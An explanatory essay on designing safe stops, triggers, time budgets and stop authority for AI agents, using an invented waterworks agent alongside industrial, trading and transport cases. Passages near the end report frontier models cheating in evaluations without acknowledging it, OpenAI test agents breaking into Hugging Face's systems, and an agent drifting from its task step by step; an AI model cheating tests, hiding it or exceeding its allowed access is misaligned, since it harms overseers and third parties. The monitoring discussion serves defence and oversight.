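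Even a perfectly obedient AI agent needs a fallback, because its safe stop too depends on the surrounding plant. Perez cites a proposal by Benavoli and colleagues for agents that rank a stop command above every other goal. They accept that the proposal works only if "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

### Stops that nobody orders

An AI system can also halt because of a power failure, a lost network connection or a decision by its provider. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez recounts that Anthropic restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. A waterworks whose agent ran on Fable 5 could have been without it for almost three weeks, even though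 its staff had not chosen to stop it.

The EU Machinery Regulation already requires makers to design machines so that losing or regaining power or a network connection does not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly, let settings such as pressure change dangerously, or drop anything it is holding. The European Commission suggests a reserve power supply where a machine needs power to keep pressure or temperature within safe limits.

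The fallback should take over when the agent's instructions stop arriving for any reason, without waiting for a command. If the fallback depends on the same cloud service as the agent, it will probably fail at the same time.

### The minimal risk condition of automated vehicles

A car on a motorway cannot always stop somewhere safe. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, therefore uses the term "minimal risk condition". The 2021 edition defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, the system may rely on a person to take over when it reaches its limits. At Level 4, it must be able to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

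The wording is rightly more modest than "safe state", because a car standing in a traffic lane at night is still a hazard, though perhaps a smaller one than a car driving on with a failed sensor. A hard shoulder would be better if the car can still reach it. But moving to a better place can itself do harm, as when a Cruise driverless car pulled over in 2023 with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets limits on the minimal risk manoeuvre. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the system may begin the manoeuvre once at least 10 seconds have passed since the demand started, or immediately after a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights and slows the car to a standstill, generally aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

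At 130 km/h, the top speed that the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at the limit then takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. The system therefore has to keep driving competently for more than half a kilometre after it has signalled for help. The braking limit protects the vehicles behind but lengthens the stop. A designer of any AI system has to make a similar calculation, because the faulty system or its fallback has to control the process until it reaches the safe state.

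The waterworks can borrow the idea of an ordered list of safe states, with the best first and fallbacks for when it cannot be reached. The last fallback must need as little working equipment as possible.

### Stopping only part of the system

Software offers more kinds of stop than a motor does. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asked about a stop button in the 2019 pilot version of its assessment list, which the web guide *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* quotes. The group then asked whether the stopping procedure would "abort the process entirely, in part, or delegate control to a human". This question is worth answering for each function, because one system may need all three.

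Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which cut its permissions or its access to tools. Soft stops and other partial measures let useful work continue, but each can fail in its own way.

| Measure | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the system down | The harm grows with the number of actions, and staff need time to check them | One action can be enough to cause the harm |
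| Remove permissions | The fault affects one tool or account | The system reaches the same result through another tool |
| Require approval for each action | Actions are few, important and able to wait | The approver has too many requests, or lacks the information to refuse one |
| Hand over to a person | The person is ready, and there is time to understand the situation | The person takes over too late or makes the wrong correction |
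| Switch to a conventional controller | The process must continue, and simple rules can keep it safe | The controller shares the faulty sensor, or its settings are out of date |
| Shut down | The work can wait, or nothing the system does can be trusted | Something that people depend on stops too |

Slowing down is the easiest kind of stop to misuse. A limit of 100 texts an hour would reduce how many wrong bills went out, but a false message about contaminated water could hurt the first family to read it. Slowing the dosing agent would make matters worse, because the pump would follow an old instruction for longer while the flow changed.

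Permissions work best when they are narrow. If the agent has separate accounts for orders and messages, staff can close one and leave the other open. If a single administrator account covers everything, they have to choose under pressure between stopping too much and stopping too little. Removing a permission is more reliable than telling the agent not to use a tool, since the agent might ignore or misunderstand the instruction.

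Approval suits chemical orders because there may be only four a month, and a buyer can compare each one with the stock and the usual price. Dosing would need approval every minute, so the person would mostly be clicking "yes" without checking.

A conventional controller follows fixed rules, such as adding a set amount of disinfectant per litre. It is usually less precise than the AI system it replaces, but far easier to check. Its main weakness is that it may depend on the same equipment as the AI system. If both read the same faulty sensor, switching to the controller does not fix the problem.

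### Handing over to someone who is not ready

Handing control back to a person can be riskier than it looks, because the system tends to hand over when conditions are unusual, which is also when someone new to the situation needs longest to understand it. Perez points out that vigilance declines when people monitor a process that rarely demands action. Operators also get less practice as the agent's normal performance improves.

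If the agent detects conflicting sensor readings at 03:00, sounds an alarm and releases control of the pump, the night operator may be inspecting a filter at the other end of the site. After reaching the control room six minutes later, the operator would have to find out how much water is flowing, what the pump is doing, which sensor to believe and whether anyone has changed the chemical. A hurried operator, unaware of the uncertainty the agent had detected, might trust the low reading and raise the dose.

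Stabilising the process before calling the operator is safer. Perez observes that the safest arrangement is sometimes for the machine to stop itself before summoning anyone. At 03:00 the conventional controller would take over the pump immediately, and the operator would arrive to find water that was fit to drink and a problem that could wait half an hour. The alarm should also show the last few doses, the conflicting readings and what the fallback is doing.

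Limiting what the person has to do also helps. Under the Machinery Regulation, a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor therefore never has to take over the detailed driving, which a person watching a screen might do worse than the machine. The supervisor must also be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly.

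A handover is still the right choice for work that depends on judgement and can wait. A benefits agency that stops its decision program can pass new claims to caseworkers if it has enough of them. If the program handled 500 claims a day and the caseworkers can manage 80, the queue grows by 420 a day and will include claimants with no income. The agency would need a way to identify urgent claims, or a rule for making provisional payments.

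### Three safe states for the waterworks

The works now chooses a safe state for each function. All the equipment and numbers here are invented.

| Function | Safe state | Kind of stop | How long it can last | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing | The agent has no control of the pump, and the water is still disinfected | Switch to a conventional controller | Weeks, with daily checks | Close the outlet and supply the town from a reserve tank |
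| Chemical orders | No order leaves without a person placing it | Remove the agent's access to the supplier account | Indefinitely, if a buyer takes over within a week | Ask the supplier to refuse the agent's orders |
| Customer messages | The agent can send nothing, and staff can still send warnings | Shut down the agent's channel and hand over to a person | Indefinitely for routine messages; 30 minutes without a sender in an emergency | Use local radio and loudspeaker vans |

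Dosing needs the most complex arrangement because neither stopping the pump nor letting it carry on is safe. When the stop cuts the agent's link to the pump, the conventional controller takes over and adds a fixed amount of disinfectant per litre, so the dose remains right when the flow falls at night. The controller reads its own flow meter and has an upper limit that the agent cannot change. If the agent was acting on readings from a faulty disinfectant sensor, the controller is unaffected because it does not use that sensor.

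The controller would not prevent the worst case in the works' grading, in which a manager fills the tank with a stronger chemical, because it would still add the volume meant for the normal one. An independent instrument must therefore measure the disinfectant in the outgoing water. If the reading is still too high after the switch, the works stops the pump and closes the outlet, and a reserve tank of treated water supplies the town for six hours.

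The works should close the outlet only when the conventional controller isn't enough. Closing it prevents any doubtful water from leaving, but every closure, including one after a false alarm, leaves six hours before the tank runs dry. If that happens, the works would have to choose between supplying undisinfected water with advice to boil it and supplying no water at all, which would also leave firefighters without any. The works should agree that choice with the health authority now.

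Orders are far simpler. With ten days of stock and a delivery time of three days, the works has a week before it needs to order more. It can therefore cut off the agent's access at once, and an unnecessary stop does almost no harm. The danger is that everyone forgets the agent used to do the ordering. An alarm that doesn't depend on the agent and goes off when five days of stock remain would leave two days to place an order.

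Sending no messages is safe on an ordinary day, but it is dangerous after a burst main, when customers may need a warning. The stop should therefore block everything the agent tries to send, while a duty manager can still send prewritten warnings through a separate account. The manager needs to be able to reach the customer list and the warning texts when the agent is off. The 30-minute limit leaves people 10 minutes to read a warning before bad water that has just left the works reaches the first tap.

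The works could fit a separate stop button for each of the three functions, which is useful when staff know that only one is faulty. It also needs one emergency stop for the whole agent, because an operator who sees a strange dose cannot know whether the orders and messages are wrong as well. That stop would put each function into its own safe state, so the operator would not have to remember how those states differ.

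## Setting the triggers and the time allowed

Pressing the waterworks' emergency stop is always safer than leaving it alone, but it protects nobody if the bad water has already reached the taps. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the cybersecurity company Mitiga said of a new product for shutting down AI agents that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". The designer has to decide what will trigger each stop, and how quickly.

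### The time budget

Four things have to happen before a stop protects anyone. A person or an instrument detects the problem, a person or a device decides to stop, the stop takes effect, and the process settles into its safe state. Together they must take less time than the hazard needs to cause harm:

detection + decision + action + settling < time to harm

The time allowed runs from the start of the fault, which may be long before any alarm. If a sensor fails at 02:00 and the alarm sounds at 02:20, twenty minutes of that time have passed before anyone can act.

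Process engineers use the term "process safety time" for the time to harm, measured from a failure to the hazardous event that would follow if no protection acted. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, has a very similar quantity called the fault-tolerant time interval. Many process engineers let automatic protection use only half of the process safety time, because their figures for both the hazard and the response are estimates.

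For factory machines, ISO 13855 turns the time budget into a distance. A light curtain is a set of beams in front of a dangerous machine, which stops when a hand breaks a beam. The curtain must stand far enough away for the machine to stop before the hand arrives. The standard's 2010 edition gives the minimum distance as:

S = K × T + C

S is the distance in millimetres, K is the speed of the hand, and T is the time the machine takes to stop after the beam is broken. C allows for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it. A curtain's resolution, d, is the size of the smallest object it detects. For resolutions of up to 40 mm, Datalogic's *Photoelectric Devices for Safety* gives K as 2,000 mm per second and C as 8 × (d − 14).

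The supplier boxic24 gives an example with a resolution of 30 mm and a response time of 0.2 seconds. C is 8 × 16 = 128 mm, and the distance S is 2,000 × 0.2 + 128 = 528 mm. Because this exceeds 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with a hand speed of 1,600 mm per second, which gives 448 mm. The distance must still be at least 500 mm, so the curtain goes 500 mm from the blade.

Suppose worn brakes later lengthen the stopping time to 0.5 seconds. The minimum distance becomes 1,600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 mm. If nobody moves the curtain, a hand could reach the blade after about 0.23 seconds, more than a quarter of a second before the blade stops. A software update that slows down a safety device has the same effect, so the designer should recalculate the budget after every change to the stop.

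ISO (2024) has since replaced the 2010 edition. The formula is now S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. DDS is a more detailed version of the old C, according to Controls, Drives & Automation. Z covers further supplements. Anyone positioning a new guard should use the 2024 edition, but the reasoning about time is the same.

### The waterworks against its 40 minutes

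The numbers in this example are invented. An independent instrument samples the outgoing water every two minutes and takes one minute to analyse each sample. It trips the agent after two high readings in a row. If the overdosing begins just after a sample, the second high reading arrives five minutes later, and switching the pump to the conventional controller takes another minute.

The overdosing therefore ends after six minutes, but the overdosed water already in the pipes will reach the first tap 40 minutes after the fault began, so the people there need a warning. The time available to warn them depends on when the works calls the duty manager.

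| Stage | Alarm reaches the manager at once | Operator investigates first, then calls the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Decision | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Action: sending the warning | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Settling: people read it | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 35 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time left from 40 minutes | 5 minutes | None: 10 minutes late |

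The works can gain 15 minutes by alerting both people at the same time. Customer complaints would come too late, because customers can't notice a problem until the water reaches their taps.

The 40 minutes also assumes normal flow. If firefighters open a hydrant beyond the first tap and the flow through the main doubles, the water arrives in 20 minutes, and neither arrangement is fast enough. The independent instrument could then send a prewritten warning by itself, saving the 15 minutes spent deciding. The response would still take exactly 20 minutes, which leaves no margin. Acting on a single high reading would save another two minutes but cause more false warnings. The works should set this faster response for high flow in advance, because the time allowed must be no longer than the shortest time in which the hazard could do harm.

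### A trip or a person

If a person's slowest realistic decision would take longer than the time allowed, the designer needs an automatic trip. The waterworks needs one for dosing regardless of timing, because it graded dosing Catastrophic. Elsewhere, the choice between a trip and a person depends largely on whether a measurement can reveal the danger. A meter can measure disinfectant but can't show that a fluent message about water safety is false, so a person has to read the message before it goes out.

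The trigger should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A needless stop to chemical ordering hardly disrupts the works, so a trip can block any order for an unfamiliar chemical or for twice the usual quantity until a buyer can look at it in the morning. Whatever the function, a person should be free to stop it before the trip does. Nobody should be able to raise the trip's limit during an incident, when the temptation to keep things running is greatest.

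The limit has to lie above normal variation and far enough below the harmful level for the stop to work. The highest limit that still leaves enough time is:

harmful level − (rate of rise × response time)

Suppose disinfectant becomes harmful at 10 units, normal water stays below 1.2, and the worst credible fault raises the level by half a unit a minute. Detection and switching take up to six minutes, during which the level can rise by 3 units, so the limit can be no higher than 7.

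A lower limit catches faults earlier but can cause more false trips. The instrument takes 720 readings a day. If random error pushes one normal reading in 1,000 over the limit, stopping the agent on a single high reading would cause about five false trips a week. Requiring two high readings in a row would reduce that to about one in four years, but delay each real trip by two minutes. This works only if the errors are independent, and dirt on the instrument would probably distort both readings.

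### When stopping pays

When the evidence is ambiguous, a person has to decide whether a suspicion justifies a stop. A simple rule compares the expected costs. In this rule, C is a sum of money, not the C in the light-curtain formula.

Let p be the probability that harm will follow if the system keeps running, and L the loss if harm follows. Let a be the share of L that stopping would prevent, and C the loss that stopping itself causes. Assume that C is the same whether or not the stop was needed.

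- Carrying on has an expected cost of p × L.
- Stopping has an expected cost of C + p × (1 − a) × L, because some of the loss may happen anyway.

Stopping is cheaper when C + p × (1 − a) × L is less than p × L. Subtracting p × (1 − a) × L from both sides leaves C < p × a × L. Stopping therefore pays when:

p > C / (a × L)

Suppose a needless closure of the outlet costs the works 20,000 and the harm would cost 2,000,000. If stopping averts the whole loss, a is 1 and the threshold is 20,000 / 2,000,000, or 1 per cent. If stopping averts only half, a is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 2 per cent.

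At a threshold of 1 per cent, the works breaks even if 99 of every 100 stops are needless, because the 100 stops cost 2,000,000, the same as the one loss they avert. Few managers would be comfortable with an operator who was wrong 99 times out of 100, so the works should agree the threshold before anyone has to defend a false alarm.

Delay reduces a, the share of the loss that stopping would avert. An operator who waits for more evidence may become surer of the danger while stopping becomes less useful. Once stopping would avert only 1 per cent of the loss, the threshold in this example reaches 100 per cent, and closure has no net benefit even if the harm is certain. But if the fault is still producing bad water, the operator should also count the new harm, and the case for stopping may be as strong as ever.

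### Where the rule fails

An average is a poor guide when a loss cannot be undone. The works can recover over the years from 100 needless closures, but savings elsewhere cannot make up for a customer's death. The works should therefore directly set the highest probability of a Catastrophic harm to people that it will tolerate, rather than derive that limit from a price for a life. It should do the same for a financial loss that would end the organisation.

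Often nobody knows p. An agent updated last week, for instance, has no record from which to calculate its chance of failure. The operator can still use the rule by asking whether there are good grounds for believing that the probability is below 1 per cent. If there are none, stopping is the better choice, provided that the safe state really is safe; closing the outlet, for example, is safe only while the reserve tank lasts.

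The rule also adds together losses that fall on different people. The works pays for a needless closure, while residents suffer most of the harm from a missed one. A manager who counted only the works' own losses would set L too low and stop too late.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, puts the loss at more than $460 million. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

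Knight had installed new code on its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had an old function that no longer checked whether it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending orders. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Between about 08:01 and the market's opening at 09:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails about the error, so the company had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it caused these losses. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. A time budget can therefore count an alarm as detection only if someone has a duty to answer it.

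Soon after the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions build up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Nothing connected the limit to the flow of orders. The monitoring screen did not raise alerts or display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At their average rate of growth, the positions would have passed $2 million in about a second, too quickly for anyone watching a screen to react.

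Staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function there too. The SEC concluded that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have let them look for the cause without adding to the damage.

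Elsewhere at Knight, one trading group already had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. The company had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in the live market. It corrected that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### What trading rules require

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must also guard against duplicate orders and orders with the wrong price or size, and each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

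In the EU, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires an investment firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm also needs a throttle on repeated automatic trades. After a preset number, the system must shut off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

A kill function would not have reversed Knight's 4 million completed trades. Limits have to apply before an order is sent, with the kill function as a second defence for orders still waiting. For an AI agent with a purchasing account, the equivalent limits would be caps on each order, on the total value and on the number of orders per hour. These caps should be enforced outside the agent.

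### Why people do not press

At about five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the machinery. Perez writes that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past before someone called emergency services after roughly 18 minutes. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

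Indifference doesn't fully explain this. Two of the riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, so they were willing to help but did not use the button. Perez also cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. Perhaps the riders never noticed the button, or did not think of it as theirs to press.

The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. On 31 July the same escalator trapped a second rider, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH (2026) reports that the person just ahead pressed the button and that the rider had a hand injury, and Axios (2026) reports that she went to hospital. The faster response is encouraging, but two incidents cannot show that the campaign caused it. News of the death may also have taught people about the button, and a helper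 one step ahead is better placed to reach it than one on a parallel staircase.

Training doesn't solve the problem either. Pilots know how to "go around", which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. They have the authority and instructions to do it when an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. Yet they go around in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project that Perez cites. Most unstable approaches probably still end in an uneventful landing, which teaches crews that carrying on works.

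Operators who watch an automated system become less attentive over time, as Norman Mackworth showed in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). His observers watched a moving pointer for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour.

People also tend to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves, which psychologists call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Some participants had an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when instruments that were always correct contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. A waterworks operator whose screen shows the agent's reassuring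 estimate of the dose is in much the same position as the participants with the aid.

### Making a stop more likely

The easiest remedy is to get people to think about the button before they need it. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) tells riders to note where the stop buttons are as they approach an escalator. But publicity can invite misuse. Perez notes that Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons unpublicised for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. A waterworks has little reason for such caution, because only staff can reach the button.

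In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer errors from automation bias if they had been told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The experiment took place in a simulator, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last through years of uneventful night shifts. Accountability could backfire if managers blame people only for needless stops.

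Aviation has responded to missed go-arounds with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. Perez gives no figure for their effect. A warning still leaves the decision to the person who has been failing to make it, and people are likely to take warnings less seriously if false ones are frequent.

A stronger remedy is to make stopping the default. When the instrument gives a doubtful reading below the trip limit, the works could give the operator five minutes to explain it. If the operator doesn't respond, the conventional controller takes over, so a distracted operator causes a needless stop instead of a missed one. This is sensible for dosing, because the conventional controller can run safely for weeks, but it would be a poor choice for closing the outlet. The five minutes must also fit within the time budget.

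### When no single step justifies a stop

A trigger that detects sudden changes will miss a system that goes wrong gradually. Perez describes an AI assistant that moves beyond its assigned task one reasonable step at a time, so the problem is visible only when the steps are viewed together. He presents this as a scenario and does not measure how common it is.

Suppose the waterworks agent raises the dose by 1 per cent a week, and a trip acts on any weekly rise of more than 5 per cent. The trip never acts, yet after a year the dose is 68 per cent higher. A trip set at 20 per cent above a fixed starting value would act in week 19.

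A running total, which engineers call a cumulative sum or CUSUM, detects the excess dose sooner. Each week the works takes the percentage by which the dose exceeds the starting value, subtracts 2 points to allow for normal variation, and adds the result to the total, which cannot fall below zero. An alarm set to go off when the total passes 20 would do so in week 8, when the dose is only about 8 per cent too high.

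The alarm cannot distinguish a fault from a good reason to change the dose, such as warmer water in summer, so it should prompt a review within days rather than trip the agent at once. Only a person should be able to change the starting value. If the agent could update it, or if the works compared each week only with the one before, the drift would count as normal.

Many kinds of drift can't be measured with a single number, as a dose can. An agent might start messaging customers about new subjects or using a tool it hadn't used before. The works can count these departures from the agent's original task and set a limit on the total. Harm that is visible only across many people needs a different kind of monitoring.

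The 2026 evidence on monitoring AI systems is mostly about sudden misbehaviour. According to Perez, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations and that none reliably acknowledged it. A drift alarm should therefore use records from the pump, the supplier and the message channel, not the agent's own account of its work. The finding is about cheating in tests rather than slow change in service, so it can't be used to estimate how often such an alarm would catch a drifting agent.

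Even a dramatic departure from a task can take days to trace. In the same month, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and Perez reports that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A monitor has far less to notice when an agent drifts from its task gradually.

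A plant that cannot rely on detecting an agent's drift can limit how long the drift lasts. As with the trading throttle, the agent's permissions could expire every month unless someone compares its record with the original task and renews them. If nobody renewed them, the conventional controller would take over the pump.

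## Deciding who may stop the system

Suppose a contractor at a waterworks smells strong disinfectant near the outlet while every screen in the control room looks normal. If only the shift operator may use the emergency stop, the contractor has to find and persuade the operator first. The waterworks should decide in advance who may stop what. It can give this power to anyone present, trained operators, an automatic controller, the agent's supplier, or a public authority. Each of these fails in some situations, so the waterworks will need several.

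### People on the spot

The nearest person can often act soonest, and a plain button requires no training or account. In a hypothetical case from Perez, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. He proposes a law requiring a marked manual control on physical equipment that an agent operates, so that anyone present can trigger a safe stop.

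Railways once gave many of their staff the power to stop a train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others carried detonators, small charges they clipped to the rail to warn the next train. A driver whose train set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger.

The usual objection to letting everyone stop a system is that some people will misuse the ability. The English train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. When anyone can press a stop button, it may also be impossible to find out who pressed it.

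On modern trains, an alarm pulled between stations only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform. This prevents needless stops in tunnels, but passengers who get no answer can become frightened. When smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about 13 climbed out onto the track. A button that only sends a request should therefore show immediately that someone has received the request.

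Trained operators are better at choosing between kinds of stop. US federal law assigns the emergency shutdown of hazardous chemical processes to "qualified operators". But operators can mistake a danger for a familiar nuisance. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff blamed rising pressure on a long-standing problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

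At the waterworks, who may make each kind of stop depends mostly on how much harm a needless one would do. The conventional controller can run the pump for weeks, so anyone on site can safely have access to the button that stops the agent. Closing the outlet uses up a six-hour reserve of water, so only the operator on shift and the independent instrument should be able to close it.

### Why a manager's consent should not be necessary

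In a hypothetical case, the agent starts threatening 2,000 customers with disconnection, sending 200 messages a minute. If a customer service clerk notices after one minute and is allowed to stop the messages, only 200 customers will receive the threat. If the clerk needs nine more minutes to reach a manager, all 2,000 will receive it.

A manager at home also knows less than the person looking at the problem, and may be under pressure to keep the service running. The designer should already have dealt with the risk that stopping makes matters worse, which would otherwise be the best reason to ask permission. If the people running the works still feel that a manager must approve an emergency stop, they probably don't trust their fallback and should fix it.

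As Perez explains, US federal law lets workers refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but a refusal doesn't stop the plant. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California began requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge order one.

Staff will still phone the manager before stopping the system if they expect to get in trouble for a false alarm. The works should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for stopping it in good faith. It should also check that each person with authority has a working stop button and enough information to use it. Otherwise the operator becomes what the researchers Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame without having had control.

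### Automatic controllers and suppliers

An automatic controller acts within seconds at any hour, without the career concerns that might make a person hesitate. But it responds only to what its sensors measure, and nobody can hold it accountable for a badly chosen limit. A named person should therefore be responsible for each limit and approve every change to it.

The company that supplies the agent may notice that several customers have the same fault before any of them understands it. It can also stop things that a customer can't reach, such as the AI model running on a distant server. But it cannot see the works' pipes and tanks, and it may lose money by stopping the system. It may also have to stop a healthy system for reasons unrelated to the works.

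For example, a US order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued the order as an export-control directive, which barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

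The government cited a way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that recognises certain requests, to block the bypass. The government checked the fix before access returned in stages. The safeguards may well have needed the repair, but deployers still need to plan for the risk that a supplier will stop the system.

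Under EU law, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system, or substantially modifies one, normally becomes its legal provider. If the waterworks did either to its agent, it could take on the provider's duties while another firm still ran the model. The contract should specify which of them will stop what, and how quickly.

### Public authorities

A public authority doesn't earn money from the system, and it can force an unwilling company to act. It can also stop the same product everywhere at once. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, without waiting for investigators to determine the cause. It allowed aircraft already in the air to land.

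Even that order came two days after China's and one day after the European regulator's. A delay of days is tolerable for a fleet that can stay on the ground, but the waterworks has 40 minutes. Some authorities also need a court order. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. A public authority is therefore better suited to dealing with a fault in a product used at many sites than with an emergency at one.

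### Checking that a stop command is genuine

A system that obeys anyone who says "stop" can be turned against its owner. Perez describes a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

Authentication means checking who sent a command. The works must also check whether the sender is allowed to order that particular stop, since a buyer who can block chemical orders has no reason to close the outlet. Perez argues that both checks, and the equipment that carries out the stop, should be independent of the agent. Otherwise the agent might decide that a valid command doesn't apply to it.

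At the works, a remote stop could go through a small separate device, in this order:

1. The manager's phone signs the command with a secret digital key and adds the time and a number that it will never use again.
2. The device checks the signature, and rejects an old command or a repeated number, so that an attacker cannot record a genuine command and resend it later.
3. It looks up which functions this manager may stop.
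4. It cuts the agent's access to those functions and confirms to the manager and the operator that it has done so.

The emergency button on the wall should work without proof of identity, because an expired password must not delay someone standing beside the danger. The locked gate already keeps most strangers away from the button. Restarting the agent should require stronger proof than stopping it, because a forged restart could put a faulty agent back in control of the water, while a forged stop switches control to the fallback.

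### What stopped AI systems in practice

The largest study of how AI systems come to a stop suggests that organisations matter more than built-in switches. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez fixed these questions in advance, set rules for resolving disagreements and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents because AI was incidental to them, leaving 1,213.

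In 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. A company that withdrew its product only after the harm was over did not count as having stopped it. The other 241 incidents divide as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
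| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a way to stop it could have existed but didn't. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop the system and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Researchers documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it.

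The pattern reverses for systems like the waterworks agent. Legal authority was the missing element in only 20 per cent of cases where the harm was physical, and in 14 per cent of cases involving agents that acted with little supervision. The rest lacked a technical means of stopping the system. The figure for agents rests on only 35 incidents, and Perez had not planned this comparison. Of the 51 physical-harm cases without such a means, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. The comparison is still a useful warning that giving an operator authority achieves little if the pump has no separate controller.

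The 80 per cent figure covers only reported incidents. An automatic stop that prevents harm is less likely to be recorded in the database, so the figure of 32 probably understates how often such stops work.

The figure of 506 is less certain. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps because he thought the main thing missing was a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thought the main obstacle was a lack of reliable screening technology would put many of these cases in the other category.

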